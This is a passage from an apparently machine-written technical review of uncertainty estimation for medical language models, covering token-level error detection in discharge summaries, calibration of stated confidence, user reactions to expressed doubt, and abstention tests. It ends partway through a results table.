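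A hospital with few labels gets the most from them by using them to set thresholds. A threshold is a single number, so setting one can take fewer labels than the 11,232 pairs MedNLI supplied for training or the roughly one thousand graded answers Kapoor and colleagues used. In the conformal example, with 99 marked answers, the shortlists contain the right answer 90% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points between calibration sets. With 999, the standard deviation would be about 1 point. This calculation assumes that the marked answers come from the hospital's own cases, so a few hundred answers from those cases are more useful for setting a threshold than any number of trivia questions.

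## Marking doubtful words in clinical summaries

A single uncertainty score is enough when the answer is a drug name or an exam option. But a discharge summary contains dozens of facts, and a doctor who knows only that the summary is doubtful still has to check each one against the patient's record. The error may be a single word. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* includes a case in which the AI summary reported a HINTS exam, an eye-movement test for dizziness, as positive when it was negative. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that clinicians often correct names, doses and details of tests.

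An average over the whole text can hide a single wrong word. Suppose a 150-token summary contains a wrong dose, a single token with probability 0.01, and every other token has probability 0.9. The average negative log-probability is 0.135. A faultless summary in which every token has probability 0.87 scores 0.139 and so looks worse. Even a reliable score for the whole text would not locate the error. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) points out that this limits the score's value to anyone who wants to correct the error and keep the rest of the text.

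*Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) instead scores every token of an existing summary. The model only reads the summary, so the method works on text written by a doctor or another model.

### Reading the summary with and without the record

The record in this study is the Brief Hospital Course, a section of the hospital notes that describes the patient's admission and treatment for other clinicians. The method has four steps:

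1. The model reads the record and then the summary. At each point in the summary, it computes probabilities for the next token, as if it were writing the text itself.
2. It reads the summary again without the record.
3. The software describes each token by up to 454 numbers, or 886 for the largest models, taken mostly from these two readings.
4. A classifier, trained on summaries in which experts have marked the unsupported words, turns these numbers into an uncertainty score between 0 and 1.

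The numbers cover four kinds of signal. Distributional signals include how the output probabilities change when the record is present, and the probabilities of neighbouring tokens. Semantic signals describe how concentrated the probabilities are and how closely the token resembles the model's preferred alternatives. Internal signals come from the hidden states and attention, the weights that control how much the model draws on each earlier token. Medical signals include whether the token belongs to a medical term and how common it is.

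The most consistent predictor was a distributional signal called delta energy. Before the softmax function turns them into probabilities, the model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a raw score $z_v$. Energy combines all these scores into one number, and delta energy is the difference the record makes to it:

$$E = -\log \sum_v e^{z_v}, \qquad \Delta E = E_{\text{with record}} - E_{\text{without record}}$$

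A related signal, pointwise mutual information (PMI), is the change in the log-probability of the token that actually appears in the summary:

$$\text{PMI} = \log p_{\text{with record}} - \log p_{\text{without record}}$$

Suppose a summary tells the patient to take metoprolol, a heart drug, and the model considers only three doses: 25, 50 and 100 mg. Without the record, their raw scores are 2, 2 and 1. If the record gives the dose as 25 mg, the scores become 6, 1 and 1. If the record mentions no dose, they stay at 2, 2 and 1.

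| Dose in the record | Dose in the summary | Probability without record | Probability with record | PMI | Delta energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mg | 25 mg | 0.42 | 0.99 | +0.85 | −3.15 |
| 25 mg | 50 mg | 0.42 | 0.01 | −4.15 | −3.15 |
| None | 50 mg | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |

Delta energy is the same for the right dose and the wrong one because the model computes the raw scores before it processes the dose given in the summary. The signal indicates whether the record is relevant to that point in the summary at all. To separate 25 mg from 50 mg, the classifier needs another signal, such as PMI. Consistent with this, the decision-tree classifiers XGBoost and CatBoost, which can combine signals, relied heavily on the distributional ones. Logistic regression, which weights each signal separately, hardly used them.

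No single signal dominated. Delta energy ranked first but accounted for 2.65% of the total importance in XGBoost and 5.12% in CatBoost. The average probability of the five tokens on either side ranked second in both models.

A model may be unsure of only the first token of a long medical term. In an example from *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), the model was unsure of "Ant", the first of five tokens in the wrong diagnosis "Anticholinergic Toxicity", but not of the other four. Scoring each token alone could mark only "Ant". Averaging each token's uncertainty with that of its neighbours helps because it raises the scores of the other four tokens.

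### What the experts marked

The labels come from *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024). They cover 100 discharge instructions written by doctors at a Boston hospital and 100 written by versions of Llama 2 70B and GPT-4. Two sixth-year medical students marked every phrase that the Brief Hospital Course did not support, but accepted general advice such as "Please take your medications as prescribed". They agreed on 286 phrases in the doctors' summaries and 114 in the AI summaries. According to Xiao and colleagues, these phrases contain 7.33% and 2.05% of the tokens, respectively.

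A marked phrase may still be true. A doctor may have taken the fact from another part of the notes or changed the treatment just before discharge. Hegselmann and colleagues say that unsupported statements by doctors should usually not count as errors. A detector that does well on the doctors' summaries may therefore be finding many true statements whose source is elsewhere.

The labels are also imprecise. Only 59% of the marked phrases in the AI summaries were found by both students before they discussed their differences. *Enoki* (2026) adds that annotators often mark a longer phrase that contains the error. In Obeso and colleagues' example, "born in 2002", only the final digits may be wrong. They score each phrase by its highest-scoring token. Xiao and colleagues count every token separately, so a detector that marks only the wrong digits appears to miss most of the error.

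### Measuring the detection of rare errors

When errors are rare, a detector can have a high AUROC and still be of little use. Suppose a text has 1,000 words, two of them wrong, and a detector ranks the wrong words 50th and 100th most likely to be wrong. Each wrong word ranks above at least 90% of the right ones, so the AUROC is 0.93. But a doctor who works down the list has to check 100 words to find both errors.

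Precision and recall measure this problem. Precision is the share of marked words that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong words that the detector marks. As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises this trade-off and is commonly estimated by averaging the precision at each rank where a wrong word appears. In the example, precision is 1/50 at the first wrong word and 2/100 at the second, so the AUPRC is 0.02.

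A random ranking has an AUPRC about equal to the share of wrong words, so the same score can be poor on one dataset and good on another. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tried to find the token at which each false passage begins. These tokens made up 2.4% of the text, so a random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.024. One of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.90 but an AUPRC of only 0.36, which is still 15 times the random level.

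### Results on six models

Xiao and colleagues ran Reverse Probing on three general models and three biomedical ones, and compared it with eight uncertainty methods that they had adapted from other tasks. The table gives the AUPRC of the best of the eight and of Reverse Probing with its full set of signals:

| Model reading the summary | Doctors' summaries, best other method | Doctors' summaries, Reverse Probing | AI summaries, best other method | AI summaries, Reverse Probing |
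|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| BioMistral 7B | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Random ranking | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to four times, which matches the result for BioMistral on the doctors' summaries. Across all six models, Reverse Probing scored 2.9 to 6.6 times as high as the best other method on those summaries. On the AI summaries, which a hospital would most want to check, the ratio was only 1.1 to 2.1.

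The comparison favours Reverse Probing because it is the only method that learned from the experts' labels. Semantic entropy probes are also trained, but to predict semantic entropy. Adapting the methods to this task also changed some of them considerably. For semantic entropy, the model explained each sentence of the summary ten times and the software compared the explanations. A model can explain a false sentence consistently, so a low score in this comparison is weak evidence of how well semantic entropy works on questions.

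Mistral 7B, a small general model, did best, and the 70-billion-parameter models did worst. Xiao and colleagues suggest that larger and biomedical models are more confident throughout, which leaves less contrast in confidence between supported and unsupported words. In some runs they sampled the larger models' layers more sparsely, but the gap remained with the full set of signals, which covered every layer.

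The absolute scores are too low for a doctor to rely on the marks alone. On the AI summaries, the XGBoost classifier for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.94 but an F1 score, which balances precision and recall, of 0.31. If precision and recall were both 0.31, and 205 of 10,000 tokens were unsupported, the classifier would find 64 of the unsupported tokens, miss 141 and wrongly mark 141 supported ones. A doctor could use the marks to decide where to look first, but would still need to check the unmarked sentences.

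Reverse Probing is much faster than repeated sampling. It took about 17 minutes to process 100 summaries on one high-end graphics processor, including training and testing the classifier, while the three sampling-based methods took seven to eight hours. Token entropy took five minutes, but its ranking was close to random on BioMistral and OpenBioLLM 8B.

### Other hospitals and the cost of labels

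Nobody has yet shown that the detector works at a second hospital. Both datasets use records from a single hospital, and Xiao and colleagues tested only discharge summaries, not radiology reports or progress notes. Hegselmann and colleagues had limited the records to 4,000 characters to make labelling easier, so the results do not cover long and complicated admissions.

Related detectors give reason for caution. The detectors in *Grounding Probes*, which judge whether a source supports a whole response, had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.84 on summaries from their training dataset but 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries from another. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, a detector for BioMistral 7B fell from 0.72 on the medical exam questions it was trained on to between 0.49 and 0.63 on three other medical question sets. The token-level probes of Obeso and colleagues also worked on medical conversations, but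 they detect invented facts about the world and may miss a real drug that isn't in the patient's record.

A new hospital would probably need its own labels. Xiao and colleagues trained on 80 summaries from each set but did not test how many a new hospital would need. At the pace of the two medical students, labelling 80 doctors' summaries and settling disagreements would take each annotator about 29 hours. Labels from another task are a poor substitute. In *Grounding Probes*, detectors trained on 15,090 responses with human labels and source texts beat detectors trained on up to 428,619 question-and-answer examples without sources. The AUROC was still at least 0.08 higher after the researchers removed the largest other difference between the detectors.

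The small datasets also make the reported scores uncertain. A test set of 20 AI summaries contains only about 23 marked phrases. The 100 AI summaries describe 20 patients, five per patient, and Xiao and colleagues split them into training and test sets by summary rather than by patient. The same patient's record could therefore appear in both sets, which may have made the test easier.

### Surprising but correct words

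A rare diagnosis can look suspicious just because it is rare. Comparing the word's probability with and without the record should reduce this problem. For example, the model might give "phaeochromocytoma" in a summary a probability of 0.0001 without the record and 0.6 with it. The PMI is then +8.7, which is strong evidence that the word comes from the record.

The comparison is less helpful when the summary uses different words from the record. A patient's version might call the same tumour "a growth on a gland above your kidney", and the record may raise the probability of each of those words only slightly. General advice is also likely to cause false alarms, because the annotators accepted it even when it was not in the record.

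Xiao and colleagues do not break down the false alarms by type of word, so their results don't show how often correct but unusual terms cause them. *HalluEntity* (2025) found such false alarms in Focus, a general uncertainty method that ignores function words such as "is" and "to". Focus often marked names, including "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale", even when they were accurate. Reverse Probing may do better because, unlike Focus, it compares readings with and without a source, but a hospital would need to check this on its own rare diagnoses and drug names.

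### Asking a model to find or correct the errors

A simpler approach is to ask a language model which phrases the record does not support. Hegselmann and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on the AI summaries. Only 13% of the phrases it marked were unsupported, and it found 21.5% of the phrases the experts had marked. *Grounding Probes* compared the two approaches on whole responses, using the same four models for both. Classifiers that read the models' hidden states had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89, while the models' own yes-or-no judgements scored 0.42 to 0.73. The researchers used only one prompt, so better wording might narrow the gap.

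Imperfect marks can still help a model revise its text. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, had Llama 3.1 8B write discharge instructions from the same kind of record. Clinicians found 29 unsupported or contradicted items in the first drafts and 31 after the model revised them without a detector. The number fell to 22 when a second detector, a language model following a list of clinical error types, marked the doubtful parts before revision. Training the model to prefer revised summaries over first drafts reduced it to 15. GPT-5, a more capable model, produced 36 such items without these aids, so its summaries also needed checking.

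## Stated confidence in diagnosis and treatment questions

Marking doubtful words in a summary requires access to the model that reads it and a set of expert labels. A chatbot's users have neither, but they can ask the chatbot how sure it is. It usually answers with a percentage. On medical questions, that percentage is usually too high, and it often separates right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities or agreement among sampled answers.

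### From trained confidence to a simple request

The first models to state calibrated confidence were trained to do so. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to follow each answer with its confidence as a percentage, as an alternative to token probabilities, which measure uncertainty about wording as well as about the claim.

"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label. The label was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem. If GPT-3 solved 30% of a certain kind of subtraction problem, every answer of that kind got the label 30%, whether right or wrong.

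The researchers then tested the model on questions with several correct answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208?" GPT-3's median accuracy across these question types was 65%, compared with 21% in training. Its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.22 (lower is better), while the probability of the answer's tokens scored 0.37. A version trained to judge its own answers true or false, much like P(True), scored 0.34. On multiplication and division, stated confidence did worst. It scored 0.155, no better than giving every answer the same confidence, while the other two measures scored 0.104 and 0.117.

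Training therefore helped most where the right answer could take many forms, as it often can in medicine. Later researchers mostly skipped the training and asked models to state their confidence. A chatbot trained to follow instructions will give a percentage for almost any answer, but asking for the number doesn't ensure that it matches how often the model is right.

### Three measures on open-ended cases

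In *Large language model uncertainty proxies* (2025), Savage, Wang and colleagues compared stated confidence with two statistical measures on cases that the models had to answer in their own words. They used three sets of questions:

- 418 questions from MedQA with the options removed, of which 179 asked for a diagnosis and 239 for a treatment
- 200 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, all asking for a diagnosis
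- 105 cases the researchers wrote themselves, inspired by difficult patients on hospital wards, with 54 on diagnosis and 51 on treatment

Two doctors marked each answer and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 93% of answers. Accuracy was far below the scores these models reach on multiple-choice exams:

| Model | MedQA, no options | Journal case reports | Researchers' own cases |
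|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 49% | 23% | 51% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 32% | 62% |
| Llama 2 70B | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 48% | 26% | 55% |

For stated confidence, the researchers sent the question and the model's answer back to the model and asked for a rating from 0 to 100. For token probability, they took the average or the minimum across the answer's tokens. For agreement, they asked each question 15 times and compared the answers in two ways. In one, they used GPT-4 to identify the most common answer and count how many of the 15 matched it. In the other, they converted the answers into sentence embeddings and computed how similar they were.

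Agreement had the highest AUROC in six of the eight combinations of model and task. The table shows the better of the agreement measures in each case, which flatters them slightly:

| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The exceptions were Llama 3 on diagnosis, where stated confidence did best, and Llama 2 on treatment, where token probability did best. Stated confidence did better than token probability on the two newer models and worse on the two older ones, but it was too high almost everywhere.

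Nearly every measure worked better for diagnosis than for treatment. Savage and colleagues suggest that a case usually has one right diagnosis but several partly acceptable treatments, and the answer key lists only the best one. Goloburda and colleagues found a similar weakness on general questions with several correct answers.

### Why embeddings need reference cases

The two ways of measuring agreement ranked answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.79 for embeddings and 0.66 to 0.74 for GPT-4's count. But the embedding scores were badly calibrated because almost all of them fell between 0.8 and 1.0.

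Suppose a model answers a question about chest pain 15 times and says "pulmonary embolism" six times, "pneumonia" five times and "pericarditis" four times. GPT-4 counts six matches out of 15, or 40%. The similarity between the answers' embeddings might be 0.88, because short diagnoses from the same part of medicine have embeddings that are close together. If all 15 answers to another question are "pulmonary embolism" in slightly different words, GPT-4's figure is 100% and the similarity might be 0.98. Both methods rank the second answer as more reliable, but a doctor who reads 0.88 as an 88% chance of being right would trust the first answer far too much.

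A hospital could correct this with reference cases, by collecting a few hundred answers that doctors have marked and checking how often those with a similarity near 0.88 were right. If 45% were right, the software can display 45% instead of 0.88.

GPT-4's count needs less correction because its values span almost the whole scale, from one match in 15 to all 15. It was the best calibrated of the agreement measures, so Savage and colleagues recommend it to users who have no marked cases. But like semantic entropy, the count doesn't detect repeated errors and can register synonyms as disagreement.

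The comparison between the two methods isn't exact, because they select different replies. The count takes the most common answer as the model's reply, and the embedding method takes the answer closest to the average of all 15.

### Token probabilities on exams in three languages

Asking a question 15 times is slow and expensive. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, tested a cheaper measure. They gave nine models 2,522 multiple-choice questions from US licensing exams and asked for one letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. They then compared the stated confidence with the probability of the letter's token:

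| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Right above token threshold | Right below token threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 78% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 84% | 48% |
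| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 78% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 | 85% | 47% |

Token probability did better than stated confidence on every model. The stated numbers were nearly all multiples of five above 80, with medians from 90 for Llama 3.1 70B to 100 for GPT-3.5. Even at the best available threshold, filtering GPT-3.5's answers by stated confidence kept 95% of the right ones and 91% of the wrong ones.

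The researchers chose each threshold using the same questions they tested it on, so the accuracies in the last two columns would probably be closer together on new questions. The token probabilities were also too high. GPT-4's median was 100%, although it made many mistakes.

The advantage held on English-language questions from Indian exams and on mainland Chinese, Taiwanese and French exams. It was smallest for small models on the mainland Chinese questions, where the AUROC of token probability was 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Bentegeac and colleagues think these models had seen too little Chinese text. Telling a model that it was a medical expert made no clear difference, and giving it three solved examples helped only GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B.

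Token probability performed much worse in the experiment by Savage and colleagues, probably because of the answer format. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, while a written diagnosis takes several tokens and can be worded in several ways. Bentegeac and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind even on exam questions. The AUROC for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.84 to 0.77 when they used the perplexity of the whole reply, which includes the fixed words around the letter.

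The Claude and Gemini models were missing from this comparison because they did not provide token probabilities at the time.

### GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked newer models to rate their answers, with a two-step request adapted from Savage and colleagues. They drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA. The table gives averages over the specialties:

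| Model | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

GPT-5's calibration error was half that of GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but the second worst calibrated, so more accurate models were not always better calibrated. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is too small to matter, given how much both varied between specialties.

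The error varied more between specialties than between models. It averaged 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident and least accurate. Boie and colleagues suggested several possible reasons, including harder questions and less clear-cut answers, but did not test them. With only 100 questions per specialty, some of the variation is also noise.

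A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence ratings don't distinguish its correct answers from its errors. If GPT-5 had rated every answer at 97%, its ECE would still have been about 0.06, close to the actual value.

Another test of GPT-5 supports this concern. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, ChatGPT-5 was the most accurate of eight chatbots, but the correlation between its confidence ratings and its accuracy was −0.09. The correlations for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 were −0.08 and −0.07. None of the three differed significantly from zero, so a higher rating on these questions did not indicate that an answer was more likely to be correct.

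### What has improved since

The best recent models no longer rate their confidence near 100 for every answer. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a small set of general multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a wide range of confidence ratings, with clearly lower ones for its wrong answers. It tended to be underconfident, but its Brier score of 0.103 was the best of the models tested. Two models scored better than the human tester. Larger models and more reasoning generally improved scores. Newer models were not always better calibrated, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367.

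Claude Opus 4.7 may also be underconfident on medical images. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* tested it and Gemini Pro 3 on 200 cases of blistering mouth disease. Claude's ECE was 0.25 and Gemini's was 0.08, but their Brier scores were similar, at 0.104 and 0.109. A model can get an ECE of 0.25 by stating 100% confidence and being right 75% of the time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25, or by stating 75% confidence and always being right, which gives 0.06. Claude's low Brier score therefore suggests underconfidence, which is less dangerous than overconfidence but could lead doctors to recheck many correct answers.

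Other current models are still overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models from six laboratories on general questions. GPT-5.6-sol put its confidence between 90 and 100 for nearly all its answers. In the easier of two conditions, its confidence averaged 98.5, but 83% of its answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in that condition and mildly overconfident in the harder one. Across all six laboratories, the models gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence of at least 80.

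Agreement among samples was also better calibrated than stated confidence on newer models. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* asked each question 20 times. For Gemini 3 Pro, the ECE was 0.21 for the confidence stated with the first answer and 0.12 for the best-calibrated pure agreement measure. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the figures were 0.34 and 0.27. The margins of error overlap, but GPT-5 showed the same pattern.

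Smaller models have improved less. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found that larger versions of a model were more accurate but no better calibrated, and that no wording of the request reliably helped. Training can help, as it did for GPT-3. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) trained two models with 4 and 7 billion parameters to state better-calibrated confidence on multiple-choice questions about medical images. But on questions that need several steps of clinical reasoning, their confidence still did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

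### A word's probability and a patient's chance of disease

All these studies ask whether a model's answer is right. A doctor often wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that this patient has a certain disease. Before any test, that figure is the pre-test probability, and it determines what a test result means. For a pre-test probability $p$, the chance of disease after a negative test is

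$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{negative}) = \frac{(1-\text{sensitivity})\,p}{(1-\text{sensitivity})\,p + \text{specificity}\,(1-p)}$$

Sensitivity is the share of sick people who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. Suppose both are 90% for a pneumonia test. If the chance of pneumonia was 20% before the test, a negative result lowers it to about 3%, and the doctor can look for another cause. If the chance was 90% before the test, the same result lowers it to 50%.

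Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that next-word probability cannot be used as the probability that a patient has a disease. A language model learns which word is likely to come next in text. After a description of a patient and the words "The most likely diagnosis is", it might give "pneumonia" a probability of 0.9 because most writers would choose that word. But pneumonia can be the most likely diagnosis even if the patient has only a 40% chance of having it. The word's probability also drops if "chest infection" would fit as well, even though the patient's chance of having pneumonia is unchanged.

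A stated percentage can be ambiguous. "I am 90% sure" may mean that the patient has a 90% chance of pneumonia, or that the model is 90% sure of its estimate that the chance is 20%. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) adds that one number per disease combines aleatoric uncertainty, which calls for more tests, with epistemic uncertainty, which calls for a doctor.

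Gao and colleagues tested the argument on the records of 660 patients at a large US medical centre. Doctors had reviewed the charts and determined who had sepsis (43%), arrhythmia (16%) and congestive heart failure (11%). The researchers turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into a paragraph of text and obtained probabilities from Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B in three ways:

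1. They asked whether the patient had the condition, with "A" for yes and "B" for no, and took the probability of "A".
2. They asked how likely the condition was and took the percentage the model stated.
3. They fed the model's internal representation of the text to XGBoost, a standard classifier, which learned from the doctors' diagnoses.

For comparison, they trained XGBoost directly on the numbers in the records.

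The probability of "A" and the stated percentage did no better than chance, with mean AUROCs of 0.499 and 0.509. The classifier trained on the models' representations did much better. On sepsis, it reached an AUROC of 0.71 for Mistral, close to that of the classifier trained on the raw numbers. The representations therefore contained useful information about the patients that neither the answer token nor the stated percentage conveyed, though extracting it required labelled patient data.

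Calibration errors varied widely:

| Source of the probability | Sepsis | Arrhythmia | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost on the raw numbers | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Mistral 7B, probability of "A" | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B, stated percentage | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B, XGBoost on its representation | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 70B, probability of "A" | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
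| Llama 3 70B, stated percentage | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 70B, XGBoost on its representation | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The probability of "A" stayed between 0.323 and 0.337 for every patient and condition, so its apparent good calibration for sepsis is a coincidence. A constant value of about 33% is much closer to the 43% of patients who had sepsis than to the 11% who had heart failure, which roughly accounts for the errors in the table.

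Llama's stated percentages for heart failure had an error of 0.77. Since 11% of patients had the condition, this implies an average rating of almost 90%. When the researchers added the patient's sex to the description, the error fell to 0.01. Such a large change from one added detail suggests that the percentages were not based on a stable estimate of how common the condition was.

The test put the language models at a disadvantage because they received a list of measurements without the patient's symptoms or history. They also had no information about how common each condition was at the hospital, which the classifiers could learn from the patients in their training data. Both models are also old now. But doctors would face the same problem if they used a chatbot's percentage in the formula above.

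Doctors are not good at these estimates either. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* compared 553 clinicians with a language model on five short cases. In a case of possible pneumonia, the reference probability before testing was 25–42%, while the clinicians' median estimate was 80% and the model's was 72%. After a negative test, the reference fell to 10–19%, the clinicians' median to 50% and the model's to 25%. Both were too high each time, but the model was closer. After a negative result, the model's errors were smaller than the clinicians' in all five cases.

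### What people do with stated doubt

Stated doubt is useful only if it changes what people do. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 people in the United States, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers the researchers had obtained from Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers chose the questions so that exactly half of these answers were wrong.

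One group saw the answers unchanged. For the other two groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers assigned these openings at random, so doubt was no more common on wrong answers than on right ones.

| Group | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly | Confidence in the system (1–5) |
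|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 58% | 74% | – |
| System, no doubt | 81% | 64% | 3.95 |
| System, general doubt | 78% | 68% | 3.80 |
| System, first-person doubt | 75% | 73% | 3.66 |

First-person doubt ("I'm not sure") made people agree with the system less often and answer more questions correctly. General doubt ("It's not clear") had weaker effects, none of them statistically significant relative to the group that saw no doubt. One reason may be that people more often attributed general doubt to the question or its sources, and first-person doubt to the system's own limits.

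The people who never saw the system did best. On questions the system got wrong, 65% of them answered correctly, compared with 33% of those who saw its answers without any doubt. Nearly all of the people without the system (93%) searched the internet, while only 19% of the group that saw plain answers did. First-person doubt encouraged checking, as people in the group that saw it reported searching on 34% of the questions with a doubtful answer and 23% of the others.

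In the first-person group, doubt raised accuracy from 44% to 52% on questions the system got wrong, but lowered it from 92% to 89% on questions the system got right. On these rough figures, doubt placed at random does more good than harm only if the system is wrong more than about a quarter of the time. Most of the models Boie and colleagues tested were wrong on about one exam question in ten, so for doubt to help overall, they would need to express it mainly when they are wrong.

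How much people rely on an answer depends heavily on how it expresses confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 64% of those that began "I believe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". "I'm pretty sure" led to less reliance (52%) than "I'm fairly sure" (68%). Since Liu and Cohan found that models do not use such phrases consistently across topics, people may be responding to differences in wording that mean little.

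Uncertainty expressed as a number seems to have less effect than uncertainty expressed in a sentence. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) adapted the design of Kim and colleagues for 192 university graduates who did not work in medicine. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, half of which were again wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or words shaded by token probability.

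| Display | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly | Clicked a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67% | 66% | 56% |
| One score for the answer | 66% | 62% | No significant change |
| Score for each step | 67% | 65% | 32% |
| Shading on words | 73% | 65% | No significant change |

The single score, which the model stated itself, made people slightly less confident in their own answers but did not significantly change their agreement with the system or their accuracy. This does not directly contradict the earlier result, because the model's scores were often too confident, while Kim and colleagues had inserted clear doubt into half the answers. Shading words increased agreement with the system without making people more accurate, and tools that mark doubtful words in clinical summaries may have the same effect.

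Microsoft's design guidance now gives examples of first-person doubt, such as "I am 60% confident that…". It also warns that such measures can backfire and tells developers to test them with their own users. For example, people who saw the scores for each step were less likely to open the sources or search the web than people who saw no uncertainty, and one participant explained that the tool already seemed to summarise all the key information.

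## Medical questions with an option not to answer

A model that is unsure can also decline to answer. Ordinary medical exams do not test this, because every question has a right option and the model must choose an option. Several teams have therefore altered exam questions so that declining to answer is the right response, most often by removing the correct option. The models they tested usually chose a wrong option.

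### Removing the correct answer

In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) turned existing multiple-choice questions into a test called MedQAbstain. They removed the correct answer, added the option "I abstain" and presented the choice as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. Leading models rarely abstained in any version of the test, even when the researchers hid the question.

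The hidden-question result shows that gaps in medical knowledge cannot fully explain the failure to abstain. A model that can read the question may mistake a wrong option for the right one. When the question is hidden, the model has no basis for that mistake unless it recognises the options from an exam in its training text.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) measured premature closure in five models. Premature closure is the medical term for settling on a diagnosis without enough information. They removed the correct option from half of 500 MedQA questions and half of 490 questions from AfriMed-QA, which draws on African medical schools. They mixed these with the intact questions without telling the models which were which.

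The basic instructions allowed the models to abstain. The safety instructions also required them to do so unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct, and added, "It is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess." The table shows how often each model chose an option when none was right:

| Model | MedQA, basic | MedQA, safety | AfriMed-QA, basic | AfriMed-QA, safety |
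|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |

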